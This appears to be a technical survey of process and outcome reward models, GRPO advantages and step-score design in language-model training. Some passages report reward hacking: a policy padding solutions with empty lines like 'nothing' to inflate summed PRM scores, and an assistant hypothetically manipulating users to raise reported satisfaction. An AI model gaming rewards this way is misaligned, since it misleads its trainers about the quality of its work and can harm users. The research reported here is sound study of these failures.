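# Process reward models, outcome-based scalar rewards, and training on tasks without checkable answers

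## Reward models and the signals they give

A reward model scores the output of another model. Developers of language models use these scores in two ways. During training by reinforcement learning, the scores determine which kinds of output become more frequent. After training, developers can use them to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, a procedure called best-of-N. Many reward models give one number for a whole response, while a process reward model (PRM) gives a number to each step, such as each line of an algebra solution.

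Process reward models developed in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then released about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers applications that now include program code, robotics and software agents. But much of what people want from a language model, such as advice, prose or a research plan, has no answer to check, and it is unclear how much of the mathematical work carries over.

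### How a reward changes a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability and samples one of them. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, that is, a rule for choosing the next action, and calls one complete attempt at a task a rollout. Training repeats a loop: the policy produces rollouts, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the core of that adjustment as

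Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes token a after the text s. The gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. Ψ is a single number that measures how good the result was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero has no effect.

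Reward design affects the policy update only through Ψ, which contains no explanation of what went wrong. Ψ also applies only to text that the policy produced, so a good method that never appears in a rollout isn't reinforced.

The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, training never pushes against a bad rollout and only reinforces it less than a good one. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that task, and use the difference, called the advantage, as Ψ. This removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction. Many recipes also penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as.

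### Four sources of the number

The most direct source of reward is a programmatic check. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. Its reward function gives 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, where the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a short program can test. On a test of grade-school problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

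Even this signal is inexact, because the program must first find the answer in the text. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on competition problems, a more lenient extraction method sometimes raised the score by up to 10 points. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe two larger limits in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Such checks require problems with known answers, and most return only a pass or fail at the end.

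An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict the result of such a check. Developers collect solutions, mark each as right or wrong, and train a model to tell them apart. In the version that Lightman and colleagues used, the model predicts after every token whether the solution is correct, and its prediction at the last token serves as the score. Unlike the check, a trained ORM doesn't need a stored answer, so it can rank a hundred attempts at a problem that nobody has solved.

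A scalar preference model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or an AI has marked the better one, rather than on labels of right and wrong. It outputs one number for a whole response. Because training uses only the difference between two scores, the number has no absolute meaning. A score of 3 indicates a better response than a score of 2 on the same prompt, but little else.

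A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step. In Lightman and colleagues' work, labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but ambiguous or unhelpful. The model learned to predict those marks at the end of each line. Lines make convenient steps in algebra, but for other text, designers have to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

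| Signal | What it scores | What its makers must supply | Stored answer or test needed when scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | The final result | An answer, a test suite or a rule for each task | Yes |
| ORM | The whole solution | Solutions marked right or wrong | No |
| Scalar preference model | The whole response | Pairs of responses with the better one marked | No |
| PRM | Each step | Steps marked sound or unsound, or an automatic estimate of this | No |

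The source of the reward also changes what makes training hard. When the reward is learned from human preferences, the main difficulty is noise and disagreement in the judgments. If the reward comes from a check, the difficulty is instead exploration, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), because the policy must find rare successes by chance in a very large space of responses.

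### Two ways to split one number

If one score per response is too coarse, a designer can score each step of the work, as a PRM does, or score separate qualities of the result, such as accuracy and completeness. The second approach is called a dimension-level reward, and it often relies on a written rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality such as factual correctness, tone or presentation.

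If a tenant asks a model whether a landlord may keep a deposit, step scores would rate how well the model finds the relevant law, applies it to the facts and drafts the letter. Quality scores would rate whether the finished letter is accurate, complete and polite. If the model found the wrong statute, the step scores would show where the error occurred, while the quality scores would show only that the letter is inaccurate. Quality scores are more useful when every step was sound but the letter is rude. A designer can also combine the two by scoring each step on several qualities.

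Training uses the two kinds of scores differently, though, because the update formula takes only one Ψ per token. Step scores can go to different tokens, which preserves some of their detail. Scores for the qualities of a whole letter all apply to the same tokens, so the designer must first combine them into one number, usually with weights.

### A worked example

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labeling interface with a short problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction. The fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives x = 14 and the fraction 14/35.

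Suppose a policy writes three solutions. Solution A is correct. Solution B expands the bracket wrongly, gets 7, and then doubles it for no reason, which happens to give 14. Solution C makes the same mistake but stops at 7. The step scores below are invented, and each represents a PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct.

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
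| 1 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | x = 14 | 0.96 | x = 7 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Check: 14/35 = 2/5 | 0.97 | Double it: x = 14 | 0.20 |
| Product | | 0.885 | | 0.006 |
| Minimum | | 0.96 | | 0.10 |

A programmatic check on the final answer passes A and B and fails C. Any ORM trained on this check's results learns the same mistake, because its training data labels B "correct". Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own ORM labels. The step scores separate A from B at the second line.

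Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. The main alternative is to take the minimum, on the view that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Both rules score A far above B. They differ in how they compare B with C, which consists of B's first three steps. The product is 0.029 for C and 0.006 for B, while the minimum is 0.10 for both.

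Multiplying step scores can rank a long, sound solution below a short one with a doubtful step. A sound solution of 40 steps, each scored 0.98, has a product of 0.45, while a four-step solution with three steps at 0.98 and one at 0.50 has a product of 0.47. Using the minimum step score ranks the sound solution higher, 0.98 to 0.50. Lightman and colleagues note the product's slight bias against long solutions but found that it hardly mattered in practice. When their PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, using the product gave a correct one 78.2% of the time and using the minimum 77.6%, a gap of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as bad instead of good, the minimum did slightly better, 77.8% to 77.4%.

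B's third step is harder to score. It validly deduces x = 7 from 5x = 6x − 7, but it makes no progress. Lightman and colleagues did not have to label such steps because they supervised each solution only up to its first wrong step. A PRM trained that way has not been directly trained to score the steps after an error, so the 0.30 and 0.20 that make B's product so low are less trustworthy than the 0.10. Other PRMs score a step by its value, which is the chance of eventual success from that point, or by how much the step changes that chance.

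### From rewards to updates with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to turn rewards into advantages. Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* to save memory. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each token. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and rates each against the others. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

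Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The mean plays the part of the baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1 it is simply the share of rollouts that succeeded, a rough estimate of the policy's chance of success before it writes the first token.

RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but they are separate choices. RLVR determines the source of the reward, and GRPO is an algorithm for updating the model with that reward. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO, while Shao and colleagues ran GRPO with a learned reward model.

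Suppose the policy tries the fraction problem eight times and two attempts pass the check. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, in general, a success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes. Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, so the values here become +1.62 and −0.54. *SPPO* (2026) uses this form and notes that the difference fades in large groups.

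A success counts for more when it is rare. A single success in a group of eight scores +2.65, while seven successes score +0.38 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal.

Lambert's textbook describes a dispute over whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the two advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. But this gives less weight to a lone success on a very hard problem, which is perhaps the most informative event in the batch.

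With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Let A and B be the two successes, and let C be one of the six failures. B's faulty expansion and baseless doubling both receive +1.73, the same as A's correct algebra. C's first line, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct and identical to A's, but it receives −0.58. Some of this averages out over many groups, because correct first lines appear more often in successes than in failures. The doubling trick may not average out, since it always ends in a pass on this problem. Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a success or a failure, and the main argument for scoring steps is that it makes this easier.

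### Degrees of verifiability

Researchers call a task non-verifiable when no program can reliably decide whether the result is good. Verifiability is a matter of degree, although the term suggests a clean division, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees.

Some tasks have an exact answer. *ProfBench* (2025) lists the usual ones: competition mathematics with a unique solution, code that must pass existing unit tests, science questions with multiple-choice or very short answers, and instructions such as using a particular word five times. Other tasks have only a reference answer, a known good response that other correct responses need not match. For example, if the reference is a doctor's written reply to a patient's question, another good reply may be worded or ordered differently, or add a useful warning. A person or a judge (a language model asked to do the grading) therefore has to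 compare the two.

Some tasks have no reference answer available, but competent people agree on the criteria for a good one. Most nurses could list what a handover note must contain without having seen an ideal note for the patient in question. Tasks judged only by taste are harder still to check. Two careful readers can still disagree about a poem after hearing each other's reasons, and a reward designer has little to work with except a record of who preferred what. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit the less it rests on independent evidence.

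One task can sit at two of these degrees, depending on what the designer wants to know. A program that only compares numbers can check exactly whether the fraction problem ends in 14, but it cannot check whether the reasoning is sound, so it would miss the flaw in solution B. Uesato and colleagues suggest as a general rule that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits most others. Completeness is the harder requirement to meet. They give the example of question answering, where a correct reply is hard to rely on unless the user can also see its sources.

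Papers on "non-verifiable" training do not always distinguish between degrees of verifiability. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, presents two methods as extending reinforcement learning to tasks with no verifiable signal. One, by Gunjal and colleagues, derives its criteria from reference answers. The other, by Viswanathan and colleagues, uses no reference answers. It extracts a checklist from each instruction, and a program can test some of the items. A good result for the first method is weak evidence about tasks without reference answers.

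## The experiments that compared scoring answers with scoring steps

Step labels take a lot of work to produce because someone has to read every line of a solution, whereas a program can check a final answer automatically. Two teams tested whether step labels improve results enough to justify the extra work. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that step labels barely improved final answers. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a considerable improvement, but the experiments differ enough that both results can be right.

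### Grade-school problems

The experiments in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its correct answers that rest on at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters who read 200 such solutions per model. For example, one solution correctly concluded that Tyrion uses 12 face masks in two days but contained the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", so it counts toward trace error but not final-answer error.

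The policies differed in how much human reasoning they had seen. Some first learned to reproduce human-written solutions, which the team counts as process supervision because people supply every step. The others saw five worked examples in the prompt and otherwise learned from final answers. A final answer is one to four tokens long, while a full solution is hundreds.

Further training used expert iteration. The policy generated 96 solutions to each problem and was trained to imitate those that either the answer check or the ORM selected. When the team used the PRM instead, the policy generated 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the highest-scoring one. At test time, each system again generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model determined the answer.

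The ORM had much more training data than the PRM. It learned from 96 samples per training problem, labeled by the answer check. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this set was so small, the team initialized the PRM with the trained ORM's parameters. Their PRM therefore learned from outcome labels as well as a modest number of step labels.

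| Policy started from | Further training | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Five examples | Answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
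| Human solutions | Answer check | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of label made little difference to final-answer error, which was 14.8% when the ORM chose among a policy's solutions and 14.1% when the PRM chose among solutions from the same policy. The quality of the reasoning varied much more. Policies that learned only from the answer check, without ever training on human solutions, had trace errors of 12.4% or more, compared with 3.8% for the policy trained with the PRM.

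Uesato and colleagues state as a rule that training directly on final answers leaves a high trace error, but their results include an exception. A policy trained first on human solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when the ORM selected from its samples. Training on final answers therefore did little harm to a policy that had already learned to reason the way people do, provided a reward model chose among its samples.

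The trace errors are also noisy, because two raters often disagreed about the same solution. The 12.4% figure is an average; it would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough. With 200 solutions per model, the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is about one solution, which is too small to rank the best few methods. The larger gap is more credible because it appears both with and without a reward model.

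### How outcome labels taught a model to judge steps

The 3.4% result seems odd because that policy trained on the scores of an ORM that had seen no step labels. The explanation is that the ORM had learned to make predictions that resembled step labels. After every step, this version of the ORM predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time.

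They suspect that the ORM learned to judge steps because that was easier than predicting the outcome directly, which would require working out the answer. In grade-school mathematics, a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer, so recognizing faulty steps is a good way to predict the outcome. The trace errors support this account. Choosing solutions with the ORM instead of by majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, and a perfect answer check would give all of those the same score, so the ORM must have been responding to the reasoning.

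A policy trained with this ORM had already learned sound reasoning habits from human solutions, and the ORM therefore added something close to step feedback. This also explains why training with the ORM gave fewer wrong answers than training with the answer check itself (12.7% against 14.2%), even though the ORM only approximates that check.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may not extend beyond mathematics, because it depends on bad reasoning rarely producing outcomes that score well. They give the example of an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Outcome labels would teach an ORM to favor the manipulation.

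### Competition problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, and about 80 times as many step labels. Choosing from the same attempts, their PRM found a correct solution to 78.2% of the test problems, their ORM to 72.4%, and majority voting to 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts.

Several differences besides the type of label could explain the PRM's lead. The ORM trained on 100 random samples per problem, a set roughly ten times as large as the PRM's. The PRM's set consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier model had scored highly, which are more instructive than random ones. The ORM's training labels also included false positives from the answer check, such as solution B in the fraction example. Adding the PRM's solutions to the ORM's training data did not help.

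Repeating the human labeling under controlled conditions would have cost too much, so the team used the finished PRM as a substitute labeler for smaller models. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three series of reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error
- the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole
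- the result of the final-answer check

Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Training on whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM worked better than training on the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM catching false positives. They regard its verdicts as the fairer baseline, because false positives may be unusually common in MATH.

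Stopping at the first error makes the comparison easy to interpret. Step labels and whole-solution labels both show that every step of a correct solution is right. They also both show when a solution contains a mistake, but only step labels locate it, so the advantage of step labels in this experiment must come from those locations. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so labeling another one "wrong" adds little information, while locating its error adds a lot. However, a PRM supplied the labels in this experiment. Its labels are probably more consistent than those of human labelers and may be easier for another PRM to learn.

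The team used the same setup to measure how much it helped to choose which solutions to label. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then selected solutions for labeling: 80% were the most convincing ones with a wrong final answer, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. By comparing how fast performance rose with and without this selection, they estimated that labeling one selected solution was as useful as labeling about 2.6 random ones. The largest selected set performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because it used up a fifth of the available solutions. Retraining the small model along the way was unstable.

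This saving depends on being able to check answers, because the selection rule picks out convincing solutions that are wrong. Someone labeling steps in legal advice would need another way to find advice that is convincing but wrong.

Finally, the team tested the large models on recent exams that could not have been in the training data. Each method chose among 100 attempts per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
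|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM led on every exam, and the ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP subjects. The PRM's lead over the ORM was smallest on the competition questions, at about three questions out of 84. These exams still closely resemble the training problems, and other PRMs have done less well on new material. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the scores of the PRM it tested tracked correctness more closely on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of that PRM's training problems, than on other mathematics sets.

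### Reconciling the two papers

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of step labels. In their controlled experiment, a PRM trained on few labeled solutions performed about as well as an ORM trained on many, which is roughly the comparison Uesato's team had made. The PRM performed better once both had plenty of data. This explanation is plausible, but no single experiment isolates it, because the two papers also differ in the strength of the model and the difficulty of the problems. Uesato's team also started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, which probably narrowed the gap in their results.

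The papers also support different claims. Uesato and colleagues found that the main advantage of process feedback was sounder reasoning behind correct answers. Lightman and colleagues' main results count correct final answers, so they show that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but not how often the chosen solutions contain errors.

Both papers give more evidence about choosing among finished solutions than about training a policy. Lightman and colleagues never trained their generator with the PRM. A reward model that picks well from a fixed set of samples may do worse as a training target, because the policy can learn to produce text that the reward model overrates. Uesato's team did train policies with a PRM, but most of the improvement in their main results comes from choosing among 96 samples. Among the policies that started from human solutions, the one trained with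 the PRM was wrong 34.4% of the time when it gave a single answer, compared with 35.0% for the one trained on the answer check and 31.2% for the one trained with the ORM.

That is weak evidence for using step rewards in training, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, tried PRMs and abandoned them. These results also limit the claim by Lightman and colleagues that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

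### Tool use

A PRM can be useful outside mathematics without outperforming an ORM, so only a direct comparison can show whether its advantage extends to other tasks. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on tasks that require a model to chain calls to tools such as a search engine, a weather service and a Python interpreter. The benchmark has 485 questions with human-verified answers. Each step consists of the model's stated reasoning, its choice of tool, the input to the tool and, in some versions, the tool's output.

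An outcome reward model (ORM) and several process reward models (PRMs), all trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each picked one of 30 attempts per question. When an untuned model wrote the attempts, the best PRM picked a correct one 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the ORM. When a fine-tuned model wrote them, the PRM picked a correct one 60.25% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than the ORM.

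These gaps are larger than in mathematics, but they depend heavily on how the PRM's step scores are combined into one number. The 60.25% result comes from ranking each attempt by its highest-scoring step. The same PRM reached only 23% to 26%, roughly half the ORM's accuracy, when attempts were ranked by the average, minimum or product of their step scores. Nath and colleagues found that the minimum and the average lower an attempt's score for any wrong step, even if the model later recovers. The highest-scoring step tends to come late, when the model may already have what it needs to answer. A PRM used this way partly judges whether the attempt has reached that point, which is close to what an ORM does.

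PRM accuracy ranged from 45.70% to 60.25%, depending on whether the labels covered whole steps or parts of steps and whether the PRM saw the tools' outputs. The published comparison is between the best of these variants and a single ORM design.

The ORM was also unusual because its labels did not depend on whether the final answer was correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected faulty steps in the training attempts. The PRM learned to prefer each corrected step to the original, and the ORM learned to prefer the whole corrected attempt to the whole original. An original attempt that reached the right answer could therefore still count as the bad example. *ToolComp* is good evidence that a judge's corrections are more useful when attached to particular steps, but weaker evidence that step labels beat a reliable check on results. Nath's team did not test either model in reinforcement learning.

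### Fourteen subjects

The broadest comparison so far, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found no general advantage for PRMs. It tested discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs. A discriminative reward model outputs a score directly. A generative one writes a critique and then a verdict of "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several critiques.

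They first repeated the mathematical comparison using the human labels that Lightman's team had released. Among discriminative models, the PRM again did better than the ORM, and a small ORM did worse than majority voting. Generative models, which write out their reasoning, did better than discriminative ones. Among the generative models the ORM was slightly ahead, so scoring steps no longer helped, even in mathematics.

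The team then used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Here the discriminative ORM and PRM performed about equally, the generative PRM did worse, and the generative ORM did best overall. The pattern held for solutions from five language models and for reward models built on other base models. On separate medical and legal tests, the generative ORM also matched or beat the generative PRM, but it took about a hundred times as long per solution as the discriminative models.

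Every MMLU-Pro question has a stored correct option, so the study extends the comparison to new subjects but still uses only tasks with checkable answers. A PRM for law, for example, scores the reasoning behind a multiple-choice answer, which is very different from scoring open-ended writing such as a letter to a landlord.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the PRMs' poor performance to their labels. People labeled the steps in mathematics, but a language model labeled those for the 14 subjects. When the team deliberately corrupted the human labels for mathematics, the discriminative PRM quickly got worse. The generative PRM was robust to this noise, but its training data had a different problem. A filter kept only the critiques that agreed with the step labels, which removed many critiques of long solutions. Two attempts to loosen the filter did not restore performance, so the evidence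 that filtering hurt the generative PRM is only correlational.

PRMs also did poorly on solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the cases in a mathematics benchmark with human step labels. PRMs are usually trained on the assumption that every step after the first error is wrong, so they reject these solutions, and Lee and colleagues found that larger PRMs did so more often. ORMs handled them better. To test whether the ORMs had merely memorized answers, the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' accuracy dropped sharply, which fits Uesato's earlier finding that ORMs' scores depend on the reasoning.

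Whether the PRMs were wrong to reject such solutions depends on what they are used for. Some of these solutions correct an earlier mistake, and a good reward model should accept them. Others, like solution B, reach the right answer by luck. Lee's team judges solutions by their final answers, so it counts rejecting either kind as an error. On Uesato's measure, rejecting the lucky ones would be a success. The study therefore shows that PRMs lose their advantage in finding right answers, but it provides less evidence about how useful they are for finding sound arguments.

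The remaining difficulty is that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects any solution with a flagged step, it accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 55% of correct 30-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a PRM's expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. The proof assumes limits on how the models' errors vary, so the measurements matter more. Both kinds of PRM became less accurate than the ORMs at judging long solutions. When the models were used to choose among solutions, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was clearly smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the discriminative PRM's gain had almost no relationship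 to length (−0.06).

This appears to contradict *ToolComp*, where the PRM's lead over the ORM was greatest on the 62 questions that needed nine to twelve tool calls. The training data and the ranking method may account for the difference. In *ToolComp*, GPT-4o corrected each faulty step before the next one, so the PRM learned to judge each step when all the earlier ones were correct. Attempts were ranked by their best step, so one low score could not rule an attempt out. Lee's team trained its PRMs on solutions whose labels were useful only up to the first error, and by default ranked solutions by their lowest step score.

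If the problem is how step labels are defined, a different definition might restore the advantage of scoring steps. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that learns whether a step follows coherently from its context, instead of whether the step is correct in isolation. The paper reports consistent accuracy gains over earlier PRMs in subjects outside mathematics.

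## What the score of a step should measure

Designers have mainly used the score of a step to measure correctness, value or advantage. Correctness is whether the step is sound, value is the chance of eventual success after the step, and advantage is how much the step changes that chance. Most good steps do well on all three, so the choice matters mostly when a policy repairs an earlier mistake or takes a sound step that makes no progress.

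### One solution, three scores

In this example, a policy solves the earlier fraction problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, in 40% of its attempts. The chances of success below are invented. Each is the share of attempts that would succeed if the policy continued many times from that point in the solution.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards (value) | Change (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 | |
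| 1. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Yes | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 2. 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3. That gives x = 7, but 7/14 is not 2/5. The bracket should give 14, so x = 14 | Depends on the rule | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| Sum | | 1.90 | +0.60 |

The advantages add up to 0.60, the total rise from 0.40 to 1.00. The sum always equals the total rise because it adds each intermediate chance once and subtracts it once.

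Step 3 is hard to score for correctness because it builds on the error in step 2. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the text before it. The paper regards the individual correctness of later steps as ill-defined because they inherit the error, so it labels all the text through the end of each step instead of the step alone. Under this rule, every label from step 2 onward marks an error, including the label for the finished solution, even though its answer is right. The PRM then only has to find the first mistake.

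That rule suits models that rarely notice their own mistakes, but newer reasoning models often do. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had mistakes that the solutions later corrected. Three public PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the self-correcting ones.

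Under their replacement rule, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach, so step 3 is right. A language model applied the rule to produce training labels. A PRM trained on those labels picked a correct answer from 64 attempts on 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, against 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it only tied with an older PRM.

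Suppose that after step 1 the policy squares both sides of the original equation. The algebra is valid, so the step is correct, but it makes the problem harder and adds a false root, x = 14/11. If the chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the step has a fairly good value, 0.45, but an advantage of −0.15. Only the advantage shows that the policy would have done better without the step.

Correctness concerns only the text already written, a limitation also noted in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025). A step's value depends on which policy finishes the solution, because it concerns what happens next. A strong policy may recover from step 2 nearly every time, while a weak one may fail even after step 1. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore insist on separating PRMs,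 which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. Developers blur this distinction whenever they label steps by sampling completions and checking the answers.

Whether a step's score should measure its correctness or its value depends on what the solution is for. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that process rewards should serve the final result, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. That makes sense if only the answer matters. But a high value is a poor substitute for correctness for a student who reads the solution to learn algebra, or for anyone who cares about Uesato's trace error, because they need the steps themselves to be sound.

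Value and advantage also need a definition of success. In the language-model experiments described in this section, success means matching a stored answer. A correctness label only needs someone who can judge the step. For a legal argument, finding such a person may be easier than measuring a "chance of success".

### Padding and reward shaping

The values in the table add up to 1.90. If the policy inserts the line "We are looking for the numerator" after step 1, the chance of success stays at 0.60 and the sum rises to 2.50. Ten such lines would add 6 to the sum. Each line has an advantage of zero, so the sum of advantages does not change. Summed correctness scores have the same weakness as summed values, because a true but useless line can score close to 1.

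Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sum of a PRM's scores and a reward for a correct final answer. In one sample, the policy wrote short generic lines such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually lines such as "nothing", which still scored 0.13. The total came to 146, while a correct answer was worth 5. Training on the answer reward alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

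Their remedy, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. When the rewards are summed, every score cancels except the first, which cannot exceed 1, so padding adds no reward. Accuracy recovered to 30.7%, and to 31.4% when they also capped high scores. Delta subtracts in the opposite order from an advantage. The rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, so training still reinforces the step according to its score rather than the change in score. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum of the step rewards.

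Reinforcement learning has an older theory of which extra rewards are harmless. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping, which replaces the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, the potential, is any function that rates situations, and γ is a discount on later rewards, here set to 1. Over a complete solution, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The first is the same for every solution to a given problem, and the designer sets the last to zero. The shaped reward therefore ranks complete solutions as the original reward does, and the two have the same optimal policies.

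Using the chance of success as the potential gives the advantages in the table. The advantage of step 1 is 0.60 − 0.40, and that of step 3 is the outcome reward of 1 minus the preceding potential of 0.30. Summed values are not shaping rewards, because their terms don't cancel.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Maximizing the total process reward is safe if and only if, at every point, the actions that are best by process reward are also best by outcome. A tie in process reward between a good and a bad action breaks the guarantee. Potential-based shaping meets the condition, but step rewards that a designer assigns locally may not.

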